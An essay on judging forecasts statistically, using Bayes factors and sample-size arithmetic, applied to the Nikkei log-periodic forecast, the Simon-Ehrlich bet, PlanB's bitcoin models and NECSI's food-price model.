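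A judge can avoid choosing a band by comparing two bell curves. The random walk's curve is centred on the publication-day price with a spread of 25%, and the model's is centred on its forecast of 20,500 with whatever spread its makers claim. The Bayes factor is the height of the model's curve at the actual close divided by the height of the random walk's. For the anniversary close, the spread most favourable to the model is about 8%, which gives a factor of 3.6. A claimed spread of 2.5% gives a factor of 0.09, which is evidence against the model, because the error was more than three times the claimed spread. On 3 February the highest possible factor is about 10.

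So a factor of roughly 4 seems fair. That is worth having, but it leaves a reader who started at 1% below 4%.

### Rival models that predict the same rise

"The model is wrong" covers many hypotheses, including a random walk, a recovery caused by low interest rates, and a market that bounces back after long falls. Some of these also predict a rise. Suppose a reader gives equal priors to the log-periodic model, a random walk and a theory that low interest rates were about to lift Japanese shares, and that these give a rise probabilities of 95%, 50% and 90%. After the rise, the log-periodic model has a probability of 40%, the interest-rate theory 38% and the random walk 21%. The random walk is now less likely, but the other two are still almost equally likely.

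A rival forecast can also match the level. The Nikkei's year-end closes from 1992 to 1998 average about 17,490. Someone who expected the index to return to that average within a year would have been 0.078 too low in log terms on the anniversary, while the physicists' 20,500 was 0.081 too high. The comparison is a little unfair, because a suitable average is easy to pick once the outcome is known and the physicists' forecast was much more accurate on 3 February, but it shows that getting close took little theory.

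Unreported attempts weaken the evidence in a similar way. If the Nikkei forecast was the best of eight independent ones, there was a 53% chance that at least one would come this close by luck. The Bayes factor is then at most 1.9, which is no stronger evidence than a correct guess of direction.

Using Johansen and Sornette's inputs, a later reversal forecast that is equally confident but fails has a factor of 5% divided by 95%, or 1/19, which returns the neutral reader exactly to 50%. If a model claims 95% confidence about direction and the probability under chance is 50%, a hit has a factor of 1.9 and a miss a factor of 1/10, so it takes four hits to make up for one miss.

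### Does the S&P 500 failure count?

The 2002 forecast that the S&P 500 would fall below 700 by mid-2004 is the obvious candidate for a later miss, but whether it counts as one depends on how "the model" is defined.

Johansen argued that the two forecasts did not come from the same model. The wave frequency was different, the stretch of data was much shorter, and American technology shares had gone through a log-periodic bubble before their fall, while the Nikkei had not. He also found that the frequencies Sornette and Zhou had reported for falling markets around the world were spread out evenly, whereas those in the earlier cases had clustered around 6.36. If the frequencies have nothing in common, it is hard to see why the curves should be grouped together.

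Johansen wrote this in February 2003, well over a year before the outcome. That makes the defence much more credible, because forecasters often disown a failure once they know about it.

If the model is only the eleven-parameter curve for the Nikkei, the S&P 500 failure is irrelevant, but the 1999 success is not evidence about any other market either. If the model is the general idea that herding makes falling markets follow log-periodic waves, both results count. Sornette and Zhou cited the Nikkei in support of their American forecast, so the miss should count in full for them and for readers whom the Nikkei result persuaded.

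Readers who can't decide whether the miss counts against the model can give it partial weight. A random walk had about a 14% chance of being below 700 in mid-2004, and so an 86% chance of a miss. If the model gave a miss only a 5% chance, and the forecast was a fair test of it, the miss multiplies the odds in the model's favor by about 1/17. A reader who starts at 50% and uses a factor of 4 for the Nikkei success ends at 19% if the miss counts fully, 68% if there is an even chance that it was the same model, and 80% if the miss doesn't count. Whether the miss counts matters more here than the exact factor for the Nikkei success.

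### People who called the big one

The evidence so far comes from one method. Some research on forecasters in general also suggests that a striking success is not good evidence of skill.

In a 2010 study, Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang found that economists who were better at predicting extreme outcomes were worse forecasters overall. They used forecasts that economists had given to The Wall Street Journal between July 2002 and July 2005, and counted an outcome as extreme if it was at least 20% above or below the average forecast (Keohane, 2011, *That guy who called the big one?*). Denrell said in an interview that the analyst with the most correct extreme forecasts, six, had the worst overall record (Denrell, 2013, *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*). That analyst's forecasts were off by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the others.

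One of Denrell's examples is Sung Won Sohn, who correctly forecast high inflation in a survey when most economists expected it to be low. Sohn had visited a Californian company that could not keep up with demand for its $250 jeans, and reasoned that people must have money to spend. In the previous two rounds of the survey, Sohn had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55.

A correct forecast can be a bad sign about the forecaster. In a made-up example, a careful forecaster predicts an extreme rise in 2% of years, and half of those predictions are right. A reckless one predicts an extreme rise in 40% of years, and a tenth of those predictions are right. The careful forecaster therefore correctly predicts an extreme rise in 1% of years and the reckless one in 4%. If the two types are equally common, someone who learns only that a forecaster had such a success should think the forecaster four times as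 likely to be reckless as careful. The careful forecaster's extreme predictions are five times as likely to be right, but the reckless one makes twenty times as many. NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* gives Fang's explanation, that people who overreact to signals make more extreme forecasts.

A reviewer on the investment site Daily Speculations objected that the study covered only three years, which is a fair criticism. The reviewer also argued that the correlation of 0.53 between extreme forecasts and average error would arise partly by chance, because people whose forecasts are often far from the average will usually be far from the outcome. This is close to Denrell and Fang's own explanation. Denrell also told the interviewer that successful bold predictions do not signal competence "at all", which is a stronger claim than three years of data on interest rates and inflation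 can support.

Nouriel Roubini's record fits the pattern. He warned in 2006 of a housing bust and a severe recession, and became famous when both happened. In March 2009, according to Keohane, he predicted that the S&P 500 would fall below 600 that year, but the index closed the year above 1,115.

Judging forecasters only on extreme events makes the problem worse. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) demonstrated this by simulating 10,000 outcomes with a standard deviation of 1. The "perfect" forecaster knew everything that was predictable about each outcome. The "extremist" knew the same but always added 2.5 to the forecast. Across all outcomes, the perfect forecaster's average error was 0.64 and the extremist's was 2.51. But on the outcomes above 1.64, about the largest 5%, the extremist did better than the perfect forecaster, with an average error of 1.16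 compared with 1.35.

Forecasters can exploit it when people check forecasts only after a catastrophe. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) points out that exaggerating the danger then carries no penalty in ordinary years and brings great rewards in a bad one.

Lerch and colleagues show that the bias disappears if the judge sorts by forecast instead of by outcome. For price forecasts, that means collecting all the predictions of a 50% rise and counting how many came true. A judge who starts from the 50% rises that happened will nearly always find someone who predicted one and therefore looks skilled.

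Although Denrell and Fang studied people rather than formulas, their results are relevant to the Nikkei forecast because people decide which of a formula's curves to publish. It matters whether Johansen and Sornette published a bold curve because it was unusually well supported or because they tended to publish bold curves.

### The bet on metal prices

In 1980 the economist Julian Simon and the biologist Paul Ehrlich made a bet that people still cite as evidence about the world's resources. Ehrlich expected population growth to make raw materials scarce and expensive, while Simon expected human ingenuity to keep them cheap. Ehrlich chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and they staked $200 on each. By 1990 all five were cheaper after adjusting for inflation, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

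Human Progress' *Update on the Five Metals from the Simon–Ehrlich Bet* puts the average price fall at 36% after inflation. On $1,000 that would be $360, so the payment looks too large. They probably settled in 1990 dollars, which would explain the difference because consumer prices had risen by nearly 60%.

Simon and Ehrlich's bet was better designed than most forecasts. It set a date and a criterion for winning, and Ehrlich, who lost, had picked the metals. The result was still weak evidence, because metal prices can move a lot in ten years for reasons unrelated to long-run scarcity. Suppose Simon's theory implies that prices fall by 1% a year, Ehrlich's implies that they rise by 1%, and the price of the basket has a yearly volatility of 20%. Over ten years, the trend adds up to 0.10 in log terms, while the random part has a standard deviation of 0.63. Simon then has a 56% chance of winning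 if his theory is right and a 44% chance if Ehrlich's is right, so a win for Simon favours his theory by a Bayes factor of 1.3. The five metals also don't count as five independent tests, because a recession tends to lower all their prices together.

Several researchers have tested the Simon-Ehrlich bet over other periods. *Luck or skill?* (2010), by Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski, tried every ten-year period from 1900 to 2008. Ehrlich would have won 61.6% of the 99 bets, with an average gain of 12.8%, and the actual decade was one of the 15 worst for him. *Better lucky than good* (2022), by Ross Emmett and Jesse Grabowski, treated the bet as a financial contract and simulated it many times. *More evidence that Julian Simon was lucky in the Simon-Ehrlich bet* (2022) quotes their estimate that Simon would win 37% of the time.

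These results suggest Simon was lucky, but they don't show that Ehrlich was right. The 99 periods overlap heavily, and 108 years contain only ten separate decades. If each bet were a coin toss, Ehrlich would have a 38% chance of winning at least six of ten. The result also depends on the end point, because Ehrlich's best decade in Kiel and colleagues' analysis was the last one, from 1998 to 2008. Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025) judged each metal separately and found a roughly even split. Kirchner's *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years* used a different set of prices, which didn't include tungsten. After adjusting for inflation, copper and chromium cost more in 2024 than in 1980, but nickel and tin did not.

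Our World in Data argues that long-run prices are a better test than the bet, because Simon's and Ehrlich's theories were both about the long run. Prices of the five metals they bet on are not much different from what they were in 1900, though the world now mines about 40 times as much copper a year and 250 times as much nickel. This supports Simon much better than the bet did, and he may well have been right about the long run and also lucky to win.

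### Bitcoin's "worst case"

In June 2021 PlanB, a pseudonymous analyst with a very large Twitter following, published what he called a "worst-case scenario" for bitcoin. Ainslie Bullion's *The Final Dip?* lists the forecasts as month-end prices above $47,000 for August, $43,000 for September, $63,000 for October, $98,000 for November and $135,000 for December. They came from his "floor model", which used only past prices.

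| End of month, 2021 | Forecast | Actual price, roughly | Difference from forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | $47,000 | $47,000 | 0% |
| September | $43,000 | $43,800 | +2% |
| October | $63,000 | $61,300 | −3% |
| November | $98,000 | $57,000 | −42% |
| December | $135,000 | $46,300 | −66% |

By November PlanB, who had gained about 400,000 followers in each of the previous two months, was saying that the model had "nailed" three months. Strictly, it had succeeded in only two, because October closed below its worst-case price. CryptoPotato reports that PlanB called the October result "good enough". That is reasonable for a target, but a worst-case forecast fails if the price closes even slightly below it.

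The three forecasts look far more impressive than the Nikkei forecast if they are read as targets. Bitcoin stood at about $35,600 when PlanB published them. PlanB took a yearly volatility of 100% from option prices, and at that volatility a random walk had roughly a 1 in 1,700 chance of ending all three months within 5% of the targets. If each hit had a 95% probability under the model, the Bayes factor in favor of the model is nearly 1,500. A reader who was 1% sure of the model beforehand would have been 94% sure at the end of October. Two months later, bitcoin ended the year at about a third of the forecast price.

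The calculation multiplied correctly but used the wrong inputs. PlanB was one of many people posting bitcoin forecasts, and most of the new followers came because of the successful ones. Among 1,700 independent forecasters, we would expect one such run. Nobody had stated a 5% margin beforehand, and the forecasts changed from floors to targets only when they turned out to be close.

Counting hits and misses has another weakness, which is that it treats an error of 6% like one of 66%. If each of the two misses is counted this way, with a factor of about 1/19, a neutral reader would still give the model a probability of about 80% at the end of December, which is absurd for a forecast that was nearly three times too high. Comparing bell curves takes the size of the error into account, and either miss would then rule out a model that claimed to be accurate to within a few per cent.

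PlanB handled the failure of the floor model well. When the November miss was almost certain, he said on the Stephan Livera Podcast (*Is the S2F model still on track?*, 2021) that one miss does not break a model but that a second in December would. He kept to this and wrote "FLOOR MODEL FAIL" on 24 December.

PlanB was less strict with his better-known stock-to-flow model, which derives bitcoin's value from its scarcity, measured as the number of existing coins divided by the number created each year. Protos' *What's PlanC?* (2021) reports that he had promised to abandon the model if bitcoin was below $100,000 in December. FXStreet's *Bitcoin Stock-to-flow model invalidated as BTC closes 2021 below $100,000* reproduces his post of 24 December, in which he called this rule a poor attempt to explain an average and declared the model intact.

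PlanB also said in the podcast that if bitcoin did not pass $100,000 in 2022 either, the model had failed "for sure". Bitcoin was at $38,500 on 2 February 2022 (Fortune, 2022) and did not reach $100,000 until December 2024. *Dissecting the stock to flow model for Bitcoin* (Morillon and Chacon, 2022) found that trading on the model's signals was far less profitable than buying and holding bitcoin.

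PlanB had said in the podcast that bitcoin's monthly closes never fall below its average price over the past 200 weeks. On 6 December 2026, EconoTimes reported in *PlanB Says Bitcoin’s Four-Year Cycle Remains Intact Below Key Benchmarks* that bitcoin was trading below that average and that PlanB considered bitcoin's four-year cycle intact.

### How many forecasts would be enough?

If one forecast is too few, a reader may want to know how many it takes. Suppose a forecaster predicts only whether a price will rise or fall, and is right 60% of the time, which would be an excellent record. A judge wants to tell this forecaster from someone who tosses a coin, with at most a 5% chance of passing the coin-tosser and an 80% chance of passing the skilled forecaster. The number of forecasts needed is approximately:

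n = ((1.645 × 0.5 + 0.842 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5))²

Here p is the skilled forecaster's true hit rate. On the bell curve, 5% of the area lies above 1.645 and 20% lies above 0.842. For p = 0.6, the top of the fraction is 0.8225 + 0.4125 = 1.235. Dividing by 0.1 and squaring gives about 150 forecasts, and the forecaster has to get about 57% of them right.

The number of forecasts needed to confirm a forecaster's advantage depends heavily on the hit rate, and is about 37 for a forecaster who is right 70% of the time and about 620 for one who is right 55% of the time. Johansen's 2003 comment mentions a small advantage of this kind, found when he and a colleague, Matt Lee, applied log-periodic analysis to more than ten series of share prices, currencies and bonds. The results were inconclusive overall, but for American, German and British shares the rate of correct up-or-down predictions two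 to four weeks ahead was 1–5% better. If that means a hit rate of 51% to 55%, then with one forecast every two weeks it would take about 24 years to confirm a rate of 55% and about 600 years to confirm a rate of 51%.

All these numbers hold only if the forecasts are independent. Collecting enough yearly forecasts for one index would take 150 years. Forecasting many share indices at once helps less than it seems to, because the indices tend to rise and fall together.

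Precise forecasts need far fewer trials. A random walk might have only a 5.5% chance of landing in a forecast band, such as 5% either side of 20,500, while a skilled forecaster hits such bands 55% of the time. Five independent forecasts are then enough to distinguish skill from luck if the judge requires at least two hits. Luck alone would produce two or more hits 2.7% of the time, and the skilled forecaster would get them 87% of the time.

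The Bayesian calculation gives a similar answer. If each correct forecast of direction multiplies the odds by 1.9, a reader with a prior of 1% needs twelve in a row to become 95% confident. Three hits in a row on a narrow band, each multiplying the odds by 10, raise the same reader's confidence to 91%, and a fourth raises it to 99%. Johansen and Sornette could have run a test of this size by publishing bands for five unrelated markets in January 1999 and reporting all five results a year later.

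## A full assessment of the 2011 food-price model

The Food and Agriculture Organization of the United Nations (FAO) publishes a monthly index of world prices for cereals, vegetable oils, dairy products, meat and sugar. The index peaked in mid-2008 and again in February 2011. In September 2011, researchers at the New England Complex Systems Institute (NECSI) published an equation that reproduced both peaks. Six months later, they announced that new data had validated the equation, and they forecast a third, higher peak by early 2013.

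### How the model works

Lagi, Bar-Yam and colleagues (2011), in *The Food Crises*, attributed the long rise in food prices to the use of American corn for ethanol, and the two peaks to speculators who buy because prices are rising. They fitted their model to the index from January 2004 to March 2011. Apart from a small correction, the equation is:

P_next − P = k_sd × (P_e − P) + k_sp × ΔP + k_eq × ΔS + k_b × ΔB

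P is this month's food price index, P_next is next month's, and Δ is the change since last month. The first term on the right pulls the price back towards P_e, the price that supply and demand alone would produce. P_e rises along a smooth curve based on the growth of ethanol production. The second term represents trend followers, who push the price further in the direction it moved last month. In the last two terms, S is the S&P 500 share index and B is a measure of bond prices. Both coefficients are negative, on the assumption that investors leave commodities when shares or bonds rise.

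The fitted values were 0.098 for k_sd, 1.29 for k_sp, −0.095 for k_eq and −67.9 for k_b. Suppose the index rose from 205 to 210 last month, the equilibrium price is 200, shares rose by 20 points and bonds did not move. The pull towards equilibrium lowers the index by 1.0, trend following raises it by 6.5 and the rise in shares lowers it by 1.9, so the next value is about 213.6.

Lagi and colleagues said they produced the curve by adjusting four parameters. They also chose May 2007 as the start of speculation because it gave the best fit, and the ethanol curve has two numbers of its own.

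The most important number is k_sp. If it is above 1, a price rise causes a larger one the next month, until the pull towards equilibrium reverses the trend. With the published values and constant share and bond prices, the index rises and falls in a 23.6-month cycle, and each swing is about 20 times as large as the one a cycle earlier. The real peaks of 2008 and 2011 were of similar size, so the share and bond terms must have limited this growth in the fitted curve.

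### What the extension used

Lagi, Bar-Yam and colleagues (2012), in *UPDATE February 2012 — The Food Crises*, continued the curve for ten months, from April 2011 to January 2012, with the original parameters. They called the match "strikingly quantitatively accurate" and said it validated the model's predictive abilities.

The equation requires share and bond prices for every month, which the first paper describes as inputs. The authors did not forecast either, so the extension was a forecast conditional on those prices. They apparently did not feed in the actual food prices, since they described the curve as a continuation of the model's own dynamics. Leaving out food prices makes the test harder than a series of one-month forecasts that each start from the latest price. The ethanol curve depends only on the date, though the authors did not say whether they had updated it.

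Share prices strongly affect the model's results. The monthly average of the S&P 500 fell by about 140 points between July and August 2011. With the original parameters, this adds 13 points to the food index in September, and trend following increases the effect to about 80 points by January. If the authors used month-end share prices, the effect is about 40 points. Bond prices also rose, which would offset some or even most of the effect. But the actual index fell by only 16 points between March 2011 and January 2012, so someone running the equation in March with wrong assumptions about later share prices could have missed by far more than 16 points.

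The dates also weaken the claim of a prediction. The model's fit ended in March 2011, but the first paper appeared on 21 September. FAO publishes each month's index early in the following month, so five of the ten new months were already public by then. In a press release for the extension, Lagi and colleagues said the model had predicted the bursting of the 2011 bubble "at the exact time it happened". The index peaked in February 2011, within the fitted data. Most of the fall came in the autumn, after the first paper was out, but that paper showed no curve for those months.

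### The ten new months

The 2011 paper presents the extended curve only as a plot, without a table of values or a measure of its error. It does not compare the curve with a no-change forecast or a simple trend. Both benchmarks are easy to calculate from the index as FAO first published it, which was 230 for March 2011. The trend in the table continues the previous year's 37% rise.

| Month | FAO index | Error of no change | Error of the trend |
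|---|---|---|---|
| June 2011 | 234 | −2% | +6% |
| August 2011 | 231 | 0% | +14% |
| October 2011 | 216 | +6% | +28% |
| December 2011 | 211 | +9% | +38% |
| January 2012 | 214 | +7% | +40% |

The trend forecast was useless, but the no-change forecast had a typical error of only 4.7% over the ten months. The paper reports that the model's curve turned down with the index, so the model may well have done better than the no-change forecast. A fair comparison would still need a benchmark that also used the later share and bond prices, such as a simple regression of food prices on both.

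*Accurate market price formation model with both supply-demand and trend-following* (Lagi, Bar-Yam and colleagues, 2015) reports a p-value below 0.001 for these ten months but does not name the test in the main text. If it was an ordinary correlation test, the result means little. A falling straight line has a correlation of 0.92 with the index over this period, and the standard test gives it a p-value of about 0.0002. Anyone who had guessed in March 2011 that food prices would decline steadily would have passed this test, whatever the size of the decline. The paper's p-value for the whole fit, below 10⁻⁶⁰, has the same problem, because neighbouring months are not independent observations.

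The 2015 paper compared the model with two simpler ones, one without speculators and one without changes in supply and demand. Neither could reproduce both the peaks and the long rise, so the full equation fits past prices better than its parts do. For the ten new months, though, a no-change forecast would have been a more useful comparison.

### What the refits show

The March 2012 paper also included a second curve, refitted to all the data up to January 2012. The paper reported that k_sd had changed by 5%, k_sp by 2%, the share parameter by less than 10% and the bond parameter by 30%. It concluded that the market had not changed in any major way. A third set of values followed in July 2012.

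| | September 2011 | March 2012 | July 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| k_sd (pull towards equilibrium) | 0.098 | 0.093 | 0.089 |
| k_sp (trend following) | 1.29 | 1.27 | 1.25 |
| k_eq (shares) | −0.095 | −0.085 | −0.074 |
| k_b (bonds) | −67.9 | −48.2 | −15.4 |
| Growth of swings per cycle | 20-fold | 18-fold | 15-fold |

The small parameter changes in March are weak evidence for the model. New data that contradicted it would have moved the parameters further, but 87 of the 97 months in the refit were also in the original fit, so large changes were unlikely. The refitted curve matches the ten new months, but it was fitted to them, so the match is not evidence that the model can forecast.

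All four parameters moved towards zero both times. Although k_sp fell by only 3%, this and the change in k_sd together reduce the growth of the swings by about a quarter. A model this unstable needs very precise parameters to forecast a year or two ahead.

The authors say the 30% change in the bond parameter, from −67.9 to −48.2, had almost no impact because the parameter multiplies small changes in the yield on ten-year American government bonds. Their first paper, however, describes the bond series as the inverse of that yield. If they used the inverse, with the yield measured in per cent, the yield's fall from 3.0% to 2.3% in August 2011 means that changing the parameter would shift the food index by 2 points in September and about 12 by January. If they used the yield itself, written as a fraction, the effect would be tiny.

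### The third bubble

The March 2012 paper also made a forecast that is a much harder test of the model. Lagi and colleagues wrote that another speculative bubble would lift prices above the peaks of 2008 and 2011 by the beginning of 2013 (the end of 2012 in the abstract), whether or not ethanol production kept growing. This forecast has a direction, a minimum size and a date, so later data can clearly contradict it.

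Meat+Poultry's *FAO food price index declines in May* gives the February 2011 peak as 238. The index stood at 214 in January 2012, so it had to rise at least 11% for the forecast to succeed. A random walk with a yearly volatility of 10% to 15% had a 14% to 24% chance of being above 238 a year later, so success would have been fairly impressive.

The authors also correctly expected prices to dip first. FAO (2012) reported an index of 201 for June 2012, the lowest since September 2010. In the model, this would be the trough after a bubble, but FAO (2012) attributed the sharp drop in May to favourable supplies, worries about the world economy and a stronger dollar.

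The predicted new peak did not occur. The next table uses figures from MercoPress for September 2012 and August 2013, UN News' *UN reports drop in food prices for third consecutive month* (2013) for December, FAO (2013) for January, and FAO's *World food prices stay high, but steady* for the 2013 average.

| Period | FAO index | Compared with the 2011 peak |
|---|---|---|
| June 2012 | 201 | −16% |
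| September 2012 | 215 | −10% |
| December 2012 | 209 | −12% |
| January 2013 | 210 | −12% |
| August 2013 | 201.8 | −15% |
| Average for 2013 | 209.9 | −12% |

In January 2013, the lowest level compatible with the forecast was 13% too high, while a forecast of no change from a year earlier was 2% too high. The amplitude ratio is negative because the index fell slightly over the year instead of rising. The small error of the no-change forecast fits a more general finding in *Estimation of Impacts of Global Factors on World Food Prices* that the previous month's food price was the most important predictor of the current one, ahead of raw materials, fertilizer and oil.

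The authors gave no probability for the new peak. If the model implied a 95% chance of it, the missed forecast reduces the odds in the model's favour by a factor of about 16.

### Did the conditions excuse the miss?

Lagi and colleagues presented the bubble as something policy could still prevent by limiting speculation and reducing the use of corn for ethanol. New American limits on the size of speculators' positions were due by the end of 2012. If these measures had taken effect in time, the forecast would no longer have applied.

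US policy on speculation and ethanol did not change in 2012. A federal court struck down the position limits in September, two weeks before they were due to take effect. In November the Environmental Protection Agency refused to suspend the requirement to blend ethanol into fuel. Ethanol makers did use somewhat less corn after that year's drought, but the forecast had been for a bubble even if ethanol production stopped growing.

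They also wrote that the effect of speculation might change if the pool of investors grew or shrank. This condition is reasonable, but they inferred the size of the pool from how well the model fitted prices, so any miss could count as evidence that the pool had changed. Showing that speculators had left the market would require separate data on investors' holdings.

### The drought forecast

A severe drought in the American Midwest was another test of the model. Lagi, Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam (2012), in *UPDATE July 2012 — The Food Crises*, treated it as a 3% shock to the equilibrium price in July. They forecast that speculation would turn the shock into a third price spike that would begin immediately, reach the level of earlier bubbles before the end of 2012 and then go much higher. Without the drought, they expected an equally dramatic rise several months later. If speculation fell sharply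 from July, with k_sp dropping from 1.25 to 0.3, they expected only a small increase.

This forecast was clearly better documented than the March one. The paper states that ethanol use was held constant after January 2012 and share and bond prices after July, so the curve did not depend on later data. These assumptions also made a bubble almost inevitable, because k_sp was above 1 and nothing in the other markets could limit the price swings.

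FAO's food price index rose 12 points to 213 in July, and that rise was about twice the shock in the model. The trend term implies a further rise of 15 points in August. The pull towards equilibrium and the effect of rising share prices would offset part of that, but the index should still have passed 220. It stayed at 213 in August and declined from October. One flat month could be noise, but the self-reinforcing rise never started.

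Many others feared a crisis that summer. In UN News, Jomo Sundaram, a senior FAO official, called the December figure a reversal from July, when sharply rising prices had "prompted fears of a new food crisis". But the forecast went further than a warning by describing how the price rise would develop if speculation continued.

The best defence of the model would be that share prices rose in the second half of 2012. In the model, rising share prices draw money out of commodities, so a rerun with actual share prices would give a lower curve than the published one. If the new curve matched actual food prices well, that would be some evidence for the equation, but the published forecast would still have failed.

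### Later accounts

The 2015 journal article would have been a good place for such a rerun. More than three years of additional prices were available by then, but the article's comparison still ended in January 2012. It therefore included the ten months in which the model had performed well and left out the whole period of the third-bubble forecast. The article clearly states where its data end, and the fits did date from 2011 and 2012. But readers who did not know about the two 2012 forecasts would get a much too favourable impression of the model's record.

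The publicity made even stronger claims. NECSI's *The causes of rising global food prices (and the Syrian crisis)* (2015) said the results demonstrated "incredible accuracy" and that the out-of-sample fit was as good as many theories' in-sample fits. It also noted that food prices were "in retreat", but did not discuss the higher prices the institute had forecast for 2013.

The institute kept its explanation after the forecast missed. In *Prepared Remarks*, Albino and Bar-Yam (2014) named ethanol and speculation as the major causes of higher food prices since 2005. They said ethanol had led food prices to double, although the March 2012 paper had put the equilibrium price only about 50% above its level before the ethanol boom.

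The index set a new record in March 2022, but that was nine years after the deadline and does not count as a success for a forecast about early 2013. FAO changed the index's base period and coverage in 2020, so the value of 133.9 that FAO (2026) gives for October 2026 is not comparable with the 2011 figure of 238. The 2011 peak also has a different value in current FAO data.

### Ethanol and speculators as causes

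The argument that ethanol drove up food prices rests mainly on the similarity of two curves. Lagi and colleagues rescaled food prices and corn use for ethanol so that each ran from 0 to 1 between 1999 and 2010, leaving out the 2007–08 price peak. They then fitted a quadratic curve to each and found almost identical coefficients, 0.0081 and 0.0083. But any curve of this form that rises from 0 to 1 in eleven years has a coefficient of 1/11², or 0.0083, so the match came from the rescaling. Both curves steepened over time, which is some evidence of a link, but many quantities grew that way during those years.

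Later prices also fit the model badly. In September 2015 the index was about 156, a third below its 2011 peak, while NECSI itself reported that ethanol was still removing nearly 5 billion bushels of corn from the market each year. The model allows prices to fall below equilibrium after a bubble, but no third bubble had occurred to explain the drop.

The evidence for speculation is more varied. Food, silver and oil prices peaked together in 2008, which is hard to explain by the supply of any one of them, although a worldwide economic boom could also raise many commodity prices at once. Grain stocks grew fastest about a year after the first bubble, which is consistent with the paper's argument that speculators had pushed prices too high. But high prices encourage farmers to grow more and consumers to buy less whatever the cause, so rising stocks do not show that speculators were responsible.

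Some critics argued that futures investors cannot affect food prices because they never receive any food. To answer them, Lagi and colleagues interviewed people who set prices at granaries, and learned that these people start from the Chicago futures price. This shows how a futures bubble could raise the price of actual grain, but it doesn't show that speculators caused a bubble.

Lagi and colleagues dismissed contrary statistical evidence much too quickly. A 2010 study by Scott Irwin and Dwight Sanders for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, had found no role for speculation. Lagi and colleagues rejected it in one sentence as statistically invalid, citing a rebuttal on a trading website. *Crowdsourcing food security* describes the causal link between commodity futures and commodity prices as still under debate.

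Lagi and colleagues did not test trade policy as a rival explanation in their model, though they had examined weather, diets, exchange rates and energy costs and ruled each out as a major cause. Brander, Bernauer and Huss (2023), in *Trade policy announcements can increase price volatility in global food commodity markets*, studied wheat and maize during both food crises. They found that announcements of export restrictions, and even of looser import rules, can make world prices more volatile, especially when stocks are low. Lagi and colleagues' own account of rice supports this. They wrote that speculators had little direct influence on rice, and that its price spiked in 2008 because of the reaction to India's decision to stop exports. The price of a major grain can therefore peak sharply without a speculative bubble in its own market.

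### Verdict

| Claim | Extension to January 2012 | Forecasts for 2012 and 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Right, given later share and bond prices | Right about the early dip, wrong about the rise that followed |
| Size | Probably close, but the authors gave no error | Wrong; at least 13% too high in January 2013 |
| Path | The curve turned down with the index, but so would a falling straight line | Wrong; the July jump did not grow into a bubble |
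| Mechanism | Compatible with speculation and with other causes | Evidence against a constant k_sp above 1 |

The last entry does not rule out speculation as a cause of the earlier peaks. Speculators may amplify some price rises and not others, depending on stocks, interest rates or the news. But an equation that included this effect would need k_sp to change over time, and a forecaster would have to predict when it would rise above 1.
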